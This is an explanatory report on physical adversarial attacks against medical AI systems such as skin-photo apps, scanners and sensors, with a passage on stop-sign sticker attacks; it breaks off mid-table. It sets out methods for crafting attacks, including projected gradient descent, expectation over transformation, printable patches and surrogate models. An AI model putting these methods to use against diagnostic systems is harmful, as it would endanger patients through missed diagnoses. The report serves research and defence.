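# Physical attacks on medical AI: deceiving cameras, sensors and scanners

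## What counts as a physical attack on medical AI?

Medical AI systems are computer programs that interpret measurements of the body, such as photographs of skin, recordings of the heartbeat, glucose readings and scans. Most use a model that has learned from many past cases and outputs a label, a number or a written answer. A physical attack on such a system is a deliberate change to the body, the scene, the instrument or the signals around the instrument, made to make the recorded data misleading. A digital attack alters the data after the instrument has recorded them.

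Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits two research groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to compute such attacks on neural networks. A printed pair of eyeglass frames that misled face recognition was among the first attacks to work in the physical world. According to *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a research group first applied these methods systematically to medical imaging models in 2018.

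Research on attacks against medical AI and research on physical attacks have developed largely separately. Most of the medical attacks that Dong and colleagues tabulated are algorithms that alter image files. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) catalogues stickers, patches, printed clothing and projected light, aimed mostly at systems that recognise road signs, vehicles, pedestrians and faces. Neither body of work focuses on physical attacks on medical systems, so the term needs a careful definition.

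### From skin to diagnosis

DERM Zero is a medical device that assesses moles and other skin lesions from an ordinary smartphone photograph. Its maker, Skin Analytics (2026), says that it identifies harmless lesions without a second review by a clinician and flags suspect ones for medical assessment. The company's older system, DERM, is already used in British hospitals. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, that it had gone live across 18 NHS trusts. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, a dermatologist reviews the case if DERM labels a lesion as cancer or pre-cancer. Other patients get their result with advice to keep watching the lesion, so a doctor may not see a cancer or pre-cancer that DERM misses.

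Suppose a patient in a pharmacy uses an app of this kind to photograph a mole that is a melanoma. The steps from the patient's body to the model's input are called the acquisition chain, and an attacker could act at most of them.

When someone photographs a mole with a phone, a lamp or the phone's flash lights the skin, and the mole absorbs more of that light than the skin around it. The picture depends heavily on who takes it. In the study *Teledermatology Diagnostic Accuracy*, dermatology residents held the phone perpendicular to the skin, about 30 centimetres away, under even light. They placed white gauze around the lesion where possible and retook blurry shots. Patients in the same study first took their own pictures without instructions. At this stage, an attacker could draw on the skin, put a sticker beside the mole or change the lighting.

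The lens then focuses the light onto the sensor, a grid of tiny detectors that turn light into electric charge. *SoK*, a survey of sensor security (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), calls the part of any sensor that does this kind of conversion the transducer. Something stuck to the lens changes the light that reaches the detectors, and a strong enough light saturates them, so that brighter and darker areas give the same maximum value.

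The charge is weak and noisy. Analogue circuits amplify and filter it, and a converter turns the voltage into numbers. Xiao and colleagues explain that wires in these circuits can act as antennas. An outside electromagnetic signal can therefore become part of the measurement before there is a data file to inspect.

The numbers must still be turned into a picture. A phone's processor works out a colour for every pixel, reduces noise and corrects for the tint of the lighting. *General data protection regulation*, which despite its title is a paper on forensic photography, warns that automatic white balance can still leave colour errors. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) targeted the camera's processor itself and exploited slight differences between types of camera, so a pattern tuned to one phone might do nothing on another. In a scanner the corresponding step is reconstruction, a far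 larger calculation because the raw measurements look nothing like an image.

In the last step, preprocessing, the app crops and rescales the image and sends it to the model, which may run on a server or on the phone itself, as in the Android app described in *A Real‐Time Mobile AI‐Assisted System for Skin Disease Prescreening*. Changing the image at this stage is a digital attack because it alters recorded data. A physical attacker has to act earlier, and the effect has to survive the cropping.

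Wei and colleagues reduce all this to three places where a physical attacker can intervene: the object, the camera and the space between them. *SoK* (2024), a survey of cameras in autonomous vehicles (not the sensor survey with the same short title), divides the camera pipeline into four layers and attacks into eight classes, one of which, digital distortion, is not physical.

### Adversarial examples in a file

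An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) gives the usual medical example, in which subtle changes to the pixels of a radiograph cause a diagnostic system to miss a tumour or flag healthy tissue.

The mathematics is short. Let x be the finished photograph, written as a long list of pixel values, f the model, and y the correct label, here melanoma. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of the same length. In the standard formulation, which Dong and colleagues also use, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

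maximise L( f(x + δ), y )  subject to  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker changes the image to raise the loss, using the same kind of calculation that training uses to lower it. If the correct label is melanoma, a model that gives melanoma a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 under a common choice of loss, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. To raise the loss, the attacker computes whether each pixel value should go up or down, moves all of them a small step that way, cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit, and repeats. This is projected gradient descent, the method that Dong and colleagues present for finding the worst case.

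There are two common ways to measure the size of δ, which ε limits. The L∞ limit caps the largest change to any single value, so the attacker can alter every pixel, but none by much. The L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few.

L∞ and L2 can rank the same two changes in opposite order. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 255, changing every value by 2 gives an L∞ size of 2 and an L2 size of about 776. Changing a single value by 200 gives a size of 200 on both measures. The first change would be nearly impossible to see, and the second is a speck that is very large by L∞ but smaller than the first change by L2.

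The formula limits the size of the perturbation because, as Dong and colleagues explain, a small one slips past a person who checks the image. This assumes that someone checks, but where software discharges patients on its own, the result may go out before anyone looks at the photograph. An attacker could then get away with a larger change than the formula allows.

### The same problem in the physical world

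The attacker in the pharmacy cannot write values into a file. Let w be the state of the world before the photograph (skin, lighting, phone, surrounding signals), A the acquisition chain, and C(w) the set of states that the attacker can bring about starting from w. The model receives only A's output, and the problem becomes

maximise L( f(A(w′)), y )  over all w′ in C(w)

C(w) replaces the limit on pixels. It depends on money, access, skill and what other people in the room would notice, and no simple formula describes it. Many perturbations that work in a file have no physical counterpart, because no arrangement of ink and light would make the camera record exactly those values. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes a digital attack as a "virtual-to-virtual" process and a physical one as "virtual-to-real-to-virtual", with information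 lost on the way. Physical attackers usually need bigger changes because of this loss, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that their perturbations are typically large or even unrestricted.

The function A also varies from one photograph to the next, because the patient's hand moves and the lighting shifts. A careful attacker therefore designs the change to work on average over this variation, a technique called expectation over transformation.

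In a physical attack, the correct answer y must stay the same. When a person with diabetes drinks lemonade, their glucose sensor shows a higher reading, but this is not an attack because their glucose has really risen. If something makes the sensor report a rise that never happened in the body, the recorded data are misleading.

Two kinds of attack fit this formulation. In the first, the attacker changes the scene, for example by putting a sticker beside a mole, and the camera works as designed and records the altered scene correctly. In the second, signal injection, the attacker uses light, sound or electromagnetic waves to make the sensor or its wiring report something that is not there. Xiao and colleagues exclude physical adversarial examples, the first kind, from their survey because they exploit no weakness of the sensor. For a patient the distinction makes little practical difference,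 and both count as physical attacks. So does the scheme in *SenTrojan* (2026), in which the attacker plants a malicious circuit inside a sensor that later responds to a physical trigger. Ordinary signal injection, by contrast, is hard to sustain once the outside signal stops.

An attacker needs no calculus for any of this. NIST describes real attempts against a commercial detector of phishing websites in which the attackers simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

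### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, which the attacker needs to compute the direction of each pixel change. NIST regards this as a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most the model's outputs. Dong and colleagues use a separate term, no-box, for an attacker who cannot query the model, while NIST's black-box category includes attackers with no knowledge at all.

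Black-box attackers can estimate which changes to an input are useful by submitting many altered versions and watching how the outputs change. NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A program can easily send that many to a server, but taking a new photograph of a forearm for each one would be tedious.

The alternative is a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker trains and can inspect freely. The attacker designs the perturbation on the surrogate and then tries it on the real target. If it works there too, the attack transfers. NIST reports that different models tend to learn partly overlapping boundaries between classes, which helps explain why attacks transfer.

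Most perturbations are designed for one image. A universal perturbation works on a large share of images, which is useful to a physical attacker, who cannot know exactly what the camera will record. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area and designed to control the model's output. The attacker can change the pixels in that area by any amount, so an L∞ limit does not apply. An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to cause a specific one. The two are the same when the only labels are "suspect" and "harmless".

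Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases that a model gets wrong under attack. This rate is hard to interpret without the model's error rate when there is no attack. If a model misreads 30 of 100 moles under attack and misread 20 of them before, the attack raised the error rate by only 10 percentage points. Errors without any attacker are a concern with skin apps. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reported on a study that found AI apps for skin cancer detection may be unreliable.

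### What does not count

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey about robots and similar systems, sorts attacks by what the attacker compromises first. The same method works for most medical cases, but this report also has to separate edited pixels from physical patches. The survey puts both in its perception category, which covers 29 of the 58 attacks it records.

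A network intrusion does not count as a physical attack because it compromises a computer first. Someone who breaks into a hospital system and changes a patient's melanoma result has attacked the record. The camera recorded the melanoma correctly, and the model may well have identified it. NIST likewise treats attacks on the platforms that host AI systems as a matter for ordinary cybersecurity.

Editing a stored file is a digital attack, even if it causes the same mistake in the model as a sticker would. The distinction matters for defence because a digital signature attached when the picture is taken can expose a later edit, but a photograph of a mole that was altered beforehand still has a valid signature.

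The line between physical and digital attacks is harder to draw for scanners. Dong and colleagues describe two versions of an attack on MRI image reconstruction. One adds noise to the raw measurements, and the other relies on a slight rotation during the scan. Adding noise to the raw data is a digital attack, even though it happens before the image is reconstructed. The rotation is physical if the patient deliberately turns in the scanner, but digital if a researcher computes it afterwards.

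An accidental artefact can have the same effect on a model as an attack, without any intent to deceive. Pen marks that a doctor draws around a mole before surgery can do this, as can a hair lying across it. *AI-Powered Mobile App for Nuclear Cataract Detection* reports that overexposure in the pupil made the app more likely to detect a cataract that was not there. It may be impossible to tell from the image alone whether an artefact was meant to deceive. Because accidental artefacts are not chosen to cause the model's worst errors, a low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence about what a deliberate attack could achieve. An attacker could also copy an accidental artefact that reliably produces the wrong answer.

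The same definitions carry over from the phone to other instruments, although the quantities that an attacker would have to falsify are very different.

| Instrument | What it measures | What could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light reflected from skin, eye or tissue | Marks or stickers on the body, altered lighting, an obstruction on the lens, light that saturates the sensor |
| Electrode | Small voltages at the skin from the heart, brain or muscles | Misplaced electrodes, movement, outside electrical signals that the leads pick up |
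| Glucose sensor | Usually a small current from a chemical reaction with glucose in the fluid under the skin | Another substance that reacts at the sensor, pressure or heat at the site, interference in the circuit |
| Scanner | X-rays that pass through the body (CT), radio signals from hydrogen nuclei (MRI) or echoes (ultrasound) | Objects on or in the body, deliberate movement, interference with the received signal, altered machine settings |

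## Who could mount one, and what would they gain?

To mark a patient's skin, misplace an electrode or transmit an interfering radio signal, an attacker must be near the patient or have handled the instrument beforehand. Who could mount an attack therefore depends mostly on access.

Patients have the easiest access, because they control their own bodies. They can draw on their skin, move during a scan or lean on a glucose sensor without breaking into anything. A patient might want a prescription, a sick note or cheaper life insurance. Staff who handle the instrument can do more. A technician places the electrodes and positions the camera for every patient, and may be able to see the model's output and adjust the setup in response.

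A visitor left alone with a device for a minute could leave something on it that would affect everyone the device is used on until somebody noticed. Someone within signal range could interfere with the device without touching it. A supplier or repair technician could alter the hardware before the clinic switches it on, as with the malicious circuit in *SenTrojan*.

| Who | What they could change | Knowledge of the model needed | Patients affected | How long the change lasts |
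|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Own skin, posture, movement, a worn sensor | None for crude changes, a good surrogate for a designed pattern | One | Until the patient stops or removes it |
| Staff | Positioning, lighting, settings, the instrument itself | Little, if they can see the model's answers and try again | One, or everyone who uses the instrument | One measurement, or until a colleague corrects it |
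| Someone with a brief chance to touch it | An object left on the instrument or in its view | A good surrogate for a designed pattern, as there is no time to test | Everyone, until discovery | Until cleaning or inspection |
| Someone within signal range | What the sensor or its wiring reports | Often none, but they must understand the sensor | Usually one patient or device | While the signal lasts |
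| Supplier or technician | Components, calibration | Varies, and some may have the full design | Everyone, possibly at many clinics | Possibly the life of the device |

These entries are reasoning from what each person can reach. They do not summarise recorded cases.

An attacker can cause a bad reading without knowing anything about the model, but getting a particular wrong answer usually requires designing the change on a surrogate model, and a poor surrogate may not work. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, consider the black-box setting the most realistic one for medical image analysis. In one experiment, they attacked models trained on small sets of images, using surrogates trained on larger, separate sets. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased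 image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On retinal photographs, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the target and surrogate models had the same design and had both started from a model trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. With different designs, it fell only to 0.45. On pathology slides, even the more effective of the same attacks lowered the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.73. These attacks were all digital, so an outsider with a poorly matched surrogate could fail even without the added difficulty of working through a camera. Bortsova and colleagues also point out that people who manipulate diagnoses for money would often already work inside the health system, which makes the manipulation easier.

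### The argument from money

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case for taking such attackers seriously. It starts from the size of American health care, about $3.3 trillion in 2016, and the fraud within it, which one estimate put as high as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to codes for diagnoses and procedures. Some providers "upcode", choosing codes that pay more than the work justifies, and insurers respond by asking for test results as proof. Finlayson and colleagues thought it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would one day ask for a model's confirmation too, which would let anyone able to sway the model influence the payment.

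Their examples are hypothetical, though one begins with a real Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required a model to confirm that each mole needed removal, a dishonest dermatologist could alter images of borderline moles, where experts disagree and a human reviewer would struggle to spot anything wrong. Insurers could cheat as well. If they had to pay for eye surgery whenever a model detected diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes), they could alter mildly positive images so that the model detected nothing. In the only physical example, an eye doctor sticks a patch on the camera lens.

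The largest sums are in drug trials. The preprint cites a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug four years after approval. If a model measured the tumours, a company could gain a great deal by making the scans taken after treatment look slightly better. This would require regulators to accept the model's measurements as the trial's result. As of 2019 they had not yet done so, though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had expressed interest. A physical attack would also require interfering with many patients, perhaps at many hospitals, whereas a company that holds the stored scans could alter the files instead.

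A year later, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) described how this kind of cheating might escalate. If an insurer demands a photograph of the mole, fraudsters first send a photograph of somebody else's. Once the insurer checks that the picture belongs to the right patient, they alter that patient's picture instead. The article also considers a doctor with a kinder motive, who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller and words the record so that the insurer's model will approve it.

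Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, thinks the *Science* article takes this second kind of behaviour too lightly. He calls it a workaround, an input designed to make the model correct a mistake. Where nobody knows the true diagnosis, he argues, a workaround and an attack look the same, and measures against one will punish the other. A dermatologist who retakes a photograph until the model recognises a real melanoma has misled nobody, but an insurer who sees only the final picture cannot know that. Slee also objects that the article treats doctors as the likely attackers and neglects insurers. This objection is fair to the *Science* article but less fair to the preprint, which includes the example of the insurer and the eye surgery.

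### What the experiments actually did

The preprint discusses attackers' motives and also reports experiments, which were entirely digital. Software pasted each patch into stored test images at varying positions and angles, and nobody printed or photographed a patch.

Finlayson and colleagues used public data to train one model to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, another to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and a third to detect melanoma in magnified images of skin. They designed some patches using the target model and others using a surrogate model. For comparison, they also made patches from ordinary images that the model had confidently placed in the opposite class. The table gives the share of images that each model classified correctly, with the AUC in brackets.

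| Patch added | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| Ordinary image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
| Designed on a surrogate | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |
| Designed on the target | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |

The designed patches pushed the models to the wrong answer almost every time, so their scores fell close to zero, far below what guessing between two answers would give. The figures in brackets show that the ordinary patches also did substantial damage on two of the three tasks. On chest X-rays, the model's AUC fell almost to the level of guessing. It still got 92.1% right, probably because most of the X-rays showed no collapsed lung and it could score well by calling nearly all of them normal. An attacker can therefore ruin a reading with an ordinary patch,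 but needs a designed one to choose the answer.

The surrogates in this test had the same architecture as their targets, and later findings by Bortsova and colleagues suggest that this made the attack easier. According to the preprint, medical imaging also favours attackers because positioning and exposure are standardised, so a perturbation has to work under a narrower range of conditions. This is plausible for an X-ray room but much less so for a phone camera used in a pharmacy.

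### Easier ways to cheat

Insurance fraud doesn't require a physical attack on medical AI. *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual schemes by American providers: stolen patient identities, unnecessary services, services that never took place, upcoding, billing separately for things that belong together, and kickbacks. None of these involves tampering with a sensor or a scan, and a fraudster can do most of them from a desk. AI has made some of them even easier. In a case that the US Department of Justice announced in 2025, a company used an AI platform to enrol more than 300 people in Medicare plans in one day without their knowledge.

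A fraudster who needs an image can now generate a fake one with AI. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Before they knew the study's purpose, only 41% of the radiologists spontaneously identified AI-generated images. An attacker could also edit a genuine scan on its way to the hospital archive, again without any contact with the patient, and someone who only wants to cause disruption can break the machine.

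Each new check removes one of the easier ways to commit fraud. This has gone furthest in dental insurance. Pearl, which sells image-reading software to dental insurers, says in a release carried as InsuranceNewsNet's *Pearl AI Computer Vision Breakthrough* that one provider had used the same X-ray of a toothless mouth to get dentures approved for almost 40 patients. Its software flags duplicates like that one. The swapped X-ray and the check that catches it are the first exchange in the escalation that Finlayson and colleagues predicted.

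Pearl's software also approves the strongest claims automatically. So does a rival product from Overjet, according to Dentistry33's *Overjet launches the next evolution of Insurance Intelligence Platform*. Both descriptions come from the vendors, but insurers do use these products. MIT News names Guardian and Delta Dental among Overjet's customers.

A duplicate check can't catch a newly fabricated X-ray. To stop those, an insurer would need proof that the file came from a particular machine, such as a digital fingerprint that the machine stores at capture. A physical attack would then be more useful, because a patch in place before capture would defeat such fingerprints, as Finlayson and colleagues noted in a 2019 revision of their preprint. As long as an insurer accepts files without that proof, fabricating an image is easier.

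The objection also holds only if the attacker can submit files, as doctors and billing staff can. Patients usually cannot edit a hospital's images, but they can easily put something on their own skin. Lying about symptoms is simpler, though, and will often be enough.

One real case comes close to a physical attack. *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2022) describes a dentist who broke his patients' teeth with a drill, X-rayed the damage and sent the images to insurers to justify crowns. The insurers assumed the teeth were already damaged before he treated them, and paid. He billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019. He was sentenced to 54 months in prison, according to Busch in *Dentist convicted of breaking teeth sentenced to prison*.

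The release doesn't mention AI. The X-rays were also accurate, since the teeth were broken when he took them, and a model that reported a broken tooth would have been right. Still, this dentist injured people to get the X-rays he needed when he could have tried submitting someone else's, which is some evidence that people would go to this much trouble.

### When someone looks at the patient

A clinician can stop many of these attacks by examining the patient, because the examination provides information that the attacker has not tampered with. A dermatologist in the room would see both the melanoma and the sticker next to it. A nurse whose patient is chatting will doubt a monitor that shows no heartbeat.

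A clinician's check of the model's answer fails when the clinician looks only at the recorded image. Nobody can see a lung tumour by looking at the patient's chest, so a radiologist who checks the answer against the same scan relies on the same misleading data. An older scan or a second kind of test would help more. Borderline cases are also difficult, because an honest expert might agree with the wrong answer. The check is worthless if the person checking is the attacker, as in most of the fraud examples.

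Sometimes no person checks the AI's output, so an attacker has to deceive only the machine. In April 2018 the FDA announced that it had cleared the first image-reading system to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input, for eye disease caused by diabetes. DERM Zero can now identify a mole as harmless without a second review. An automatically approved dental claim may also get no human attention, and a closed-loop insulin pump adjusts the dose while its user sleeps.

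### The record of real incidents

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. The fraud schemes that Amador Medina and colleagues listed in 2026 and the dental cases above include no confirmed malicious physical attack on a medical AI system.

The absence of known cases is some evidence that this kind of fraud is uncommon today. American insurers and prosecutors have strong reasons to look for false images, and they have found reused X-rays and deliberately broken teeth. If patients or doctors were routinely getting paid by putting patches in front of cameras, a case would probably have become public by now. But the absence is weak evidence of what would happen if insurers blocked easier kinds of fraud.

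The absence is much weaker evidence about attacks on a single patient. If a clinic's software misreads 100 images a year by accident, one more misreading caused on purpose will not stand out. An investigator would have to suspect an attack first and then find some trace of it. Once the patient has peeled off a sticker, or a radio signal has stopped, all that remains may be an ordinary-looking wrong answer in the record.

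## Why do changes that work on pixels fail in front of a sensor?

Suppose the attacker in the pharmacy has computed a perturbation that makes the model classify a melanoma as harmless when software adds it to the stored photograph. To use it on the patient, the attacker has to print the pattern, stick it beside the melanoma and wait for somebody to take a picture. Digital perturbations often depend on fine differences between neighbouring pixels, which printing and photography tend to destroy first.

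### How a pattern degrades

A printer cannot reproduce every colour a file can contain, and it gets many others slightly wrong. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) found significant colour errors even in the best commercial 3D printing, and the errors varied from one print to the next.

The light in the room changes the colours again. If a camera's pixel values are proportional to the light and its exposure stays fixed, halving the light reduces a difference of 4 grey levels to 2. Tilting the phone squeezes the pattern in one direction, and moving it farther away makes the pattern cover fewer pixels, until details narrower than a pixel merge with their neighbours.

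No lens focuses perfectly, so light from one point on the skin lands on several detectors. Each detector's reading also varies randomly from shot to shot, especially in dim light. A change to a single pixel can disappear in this noise. The converter then rounds the readings to whole levels.

JPEG, the usual compressed format, saves space by storing fine detail less precisely than broad shapes. Finally, the app shrinks the picture. If it does this by averaging, and reduces a crop from 2,240 pixels wide to the 224 that a model requires, each new pixel is the average of a 10-by-10 block of original pixels.

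Lens blur and rounding can erase a fine pattern. For example, a checkerboard added to an area of even grey with a value of 120 might raise one pixel by 4 and lower the next by 4. If the lens replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it, every block holds five pixels of one kind and four of the other, so the average change is (5 × 4 − 4 × 4) / 9, or about 0.44. The values become 120.44 and 119.56, and the converter rounds both to 120, which removes the checkerboard before the image reaches the model. On textured skin, where the averages are not whole numbers, a faint trace would survive at about a ninth of the original strength.

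If we instead add 4 to every pixel in a blob 30 pixels wide, averaging nine neighboring pixels leaves the change at +4 everywhere except at the rim. Both patterns are equally large under an L∞ limit, but only the blob reaches the model. This is why patterns designed for the physical world are usually large and smooth.

### Printing the images and photographing them again

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured these losses on real photographs in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They computed perturbations with full knowledge of a model trained on ImageNet, but did not try to make them survive printing and photography. They printed altered and unaltered images side by side and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone, roughly straight on and in ordinary indoor light. Software then used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the pictures.

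They compared three ways of computing the perturbation: a single large step in the direction that raises the loss, many small steps with the same aim, and many small steps towards the label that the model considers least likely. The table gives the results for 102 randomly chosen images per method, with no pixel value changed by more than 16 out of 255. The destruction rate is the share of successful alterations that no longer fooled the model after the altered images were printed and photographed. An alteration counts as successful if the model got the original image right and the altered one wrong.

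| Method | Correct, altered file | Correct, photo of altered print | Correct, photo of clean print | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps to the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The method that almost always succeeded on the digital files did worst on paper, where it lowered accuracy by only 11 percentage points compared with clean prints. The crudest method, which changes the image in a single large step, did best and lowered accuracy by 43 points. Smaller perturbations were also more likely to stop working. When each pixel could change by at most 2 instead of 16, the share of successful single-step attacks that failed after printing and photographing rose from 12.5% to 61.1%.

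Printing only the images on which the digital attack had worked with high confidence made the least-likely-label method less effective, and the model classified 87.5% of those photographs correctly. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the method's repeated small steps produce a delicate combination of pixel values that gives high confidence in the file but is destroyed when the image is photographed.

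They also simulated individual causes on 1,000 images. Changes in brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from the first two methods, and fewer than 20% from the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% of the examples made with many small steps. Blur is more destructive because it removes the contrast between neighbouring pixels in the checkerboard, whereas brightening shifts those pixels together and leaves their contrast largely intact.

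### Designing for many photographs at once

Kurakin and colleagues had photographed flat sheets from the front. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) asked what happens when the camera moves, as it does in a car. They printed altered stop signs, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran the pictures through YOLO, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene.

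From the shorter distance, YOLO found 29% of the signs altered with a pattern computed in many small steps, compared with 65% of the clean ones. From the longer distance, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack no longer had an effect. However, YOLO already missed 72% of the clean signs at that distance, which left little room for the attack to reduce detection.

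But a coarser pattern, which they had designed on a sign classifier, did more harm from further away. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 47% of the signs with this pattern and 67% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it found only 7% and 30%. They thought the coarser pattern was easier to make out from a distance.

Athalye and colleagues cited this group's findings as evidence that standard methods fail in the physical world, and they introduced expectation over transformation as a remedy. In the notation used for digital attacks, the attacker solves

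maximise E[ L( f(t(x + δ)), y ) ]  subject to  E[ d( t(x + δ), t(x) ) ] ≤ ε

Here t is one way of taking the picture, with a particular angle, distance and lighting. E is the average over every t the attacker expects, weighted by how likely each is. The function d measures how different the altered and unaltered objects look when photographed the same way. For a targeted attack, the attacker raises the average probability of the chosen wrong label instead.

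Suppose there are ten equally likely viewing conditions. One pattern produces a loss of 5 in one condition and 0.1 in the other nine, for an average of 0.59. Another produces a loss of 1.5 in all ten. An attacker who considered only the condition where the first pattern produces a loss of 5 would choose that pattern, but expectation over transformation favours the second because its average loss is higher.

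Nobody can compute the average over every possible photograph, so the algorithm works with random samples:

1. The attacker decides which conditions may vary and by how much.
2. A program draws a batch of conditions at random and simulates a photograph of the current pattern under each.
3. It runs the model on the simulated photographs and calculates, back through the simulated camera, how each colour in the pattern should change to raise the loss.
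4. It averages these directions, moves the pattern a small step and corrects any colour outside the permitted range.
5. It draws new conditions and repeats the process. At the end, the attacker tests the pattern on simulated photographs that played no part in the design.

If the simulation includes blur, the program will tend to drop fine patterns automatically. Changing a fine checkerboard hardly alters the blurred picture, so it raises the loss much less than changing a broad area does.

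Athalye and colleagues tried this on two 3D-printed objects, aiming to make a model label a turtle as a rifle and a baseball as an espresso. Their simulation covered rotation, distance, lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. They took 100 photographs of each object from many sides. The model had recognised unaltered prints every time, but it recognised the altered turtle in only 2% of photographs and the altered baseball in 10%. It gave the attackers' chosen label for 82% of the turtle photographs and 59% of the baseball photographs. When it did not label the turtle a rifle, it often chose something related, such as a revolver or a holster.

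The experiment tested only two objects, and the photographers chose the viewpoints by walking around them. It still showed that changes in angle and lighting do not by themselves protect a model.

Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally has to be larger to remain effective across a wider range of conditions, and that if the range is too wide, no perturbation will work. The method also guarantees nothing for a photograph taken under conditions outside that range.

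### Stickers on a stop sign

A simulation can omit physical effects that its designers did not think of. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore designed their patterns using real photographs of road signs from different distances and angles, and added simulated changes in properties such as brightness. They used a mask to confine the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, because an attacker can put stickers on a sign but cannot change the background.

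They also added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce, borrowed from the researchers who made the eyeglass frames that misled face recognition. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, and then it adds up the products:

non-printability score = Σ over colours p in the pattern of ( Π over printable colours q of |p − q| )

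If a colour is printable, one of its distances is zero, so their product is zero too. Colours far from anything printable add a lot to the score, so the program moves away from them.

The group tested the stickers on a classifier of American road signs. It counted an attack as successful only if the model read the clean sign correctly from the same position and gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label, a speed limit of 45. Black and white stickers succeeded from all 15 fixed positions, and a second design, made to look like graffiti, succeeded from 67% of positions. The group then filmed the sign with the black and white stickers from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The group knew everything about the model and left attacks on unknown models as an open question.

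### The dispute over detectors

*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of these signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates, only examples and the remark that the effects were too strong to need a significance test.

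Lu and colleagues begin their explanation with the difference between a classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, and a detector, which first has to find the object. Eykholt's group had cropped every photograph by hand so that the sign filled it, then resized it. This removes most of the effect of distance and much of the effect of angle, which the attack was supposed to withstand. The crops were also only 32 pixels wide, so changing a few pixels had a large effect. A detector draws its own box around the sign imprecisely, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place each time. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had shown that a detector could be fooled, not that it was impossible.

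The cropping accounts for part of the original result. When Eykholt and colleagues later cropped the photographs more or less at random, still using classifiers, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on average, and some wrong label 90% of the time.

In December 2017, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) gave a first reply on detectors. It showed new stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO until the camera was close, but it reported no success rates. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave the full reply.

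The group needed a different loss for this attack. YOLO proposes many boxes and estimates the probability that each contains a stop sign. The program repeatedly finds the highest of these probabilities and lowers it, until none is high enough for YOLO to report a sign. The group also simulated larger changes in the sign's size, perspective and position in the scene. The table shows the share of video frames in which the attack fooled the detector.

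| Attack | Detector | In the laboratory | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
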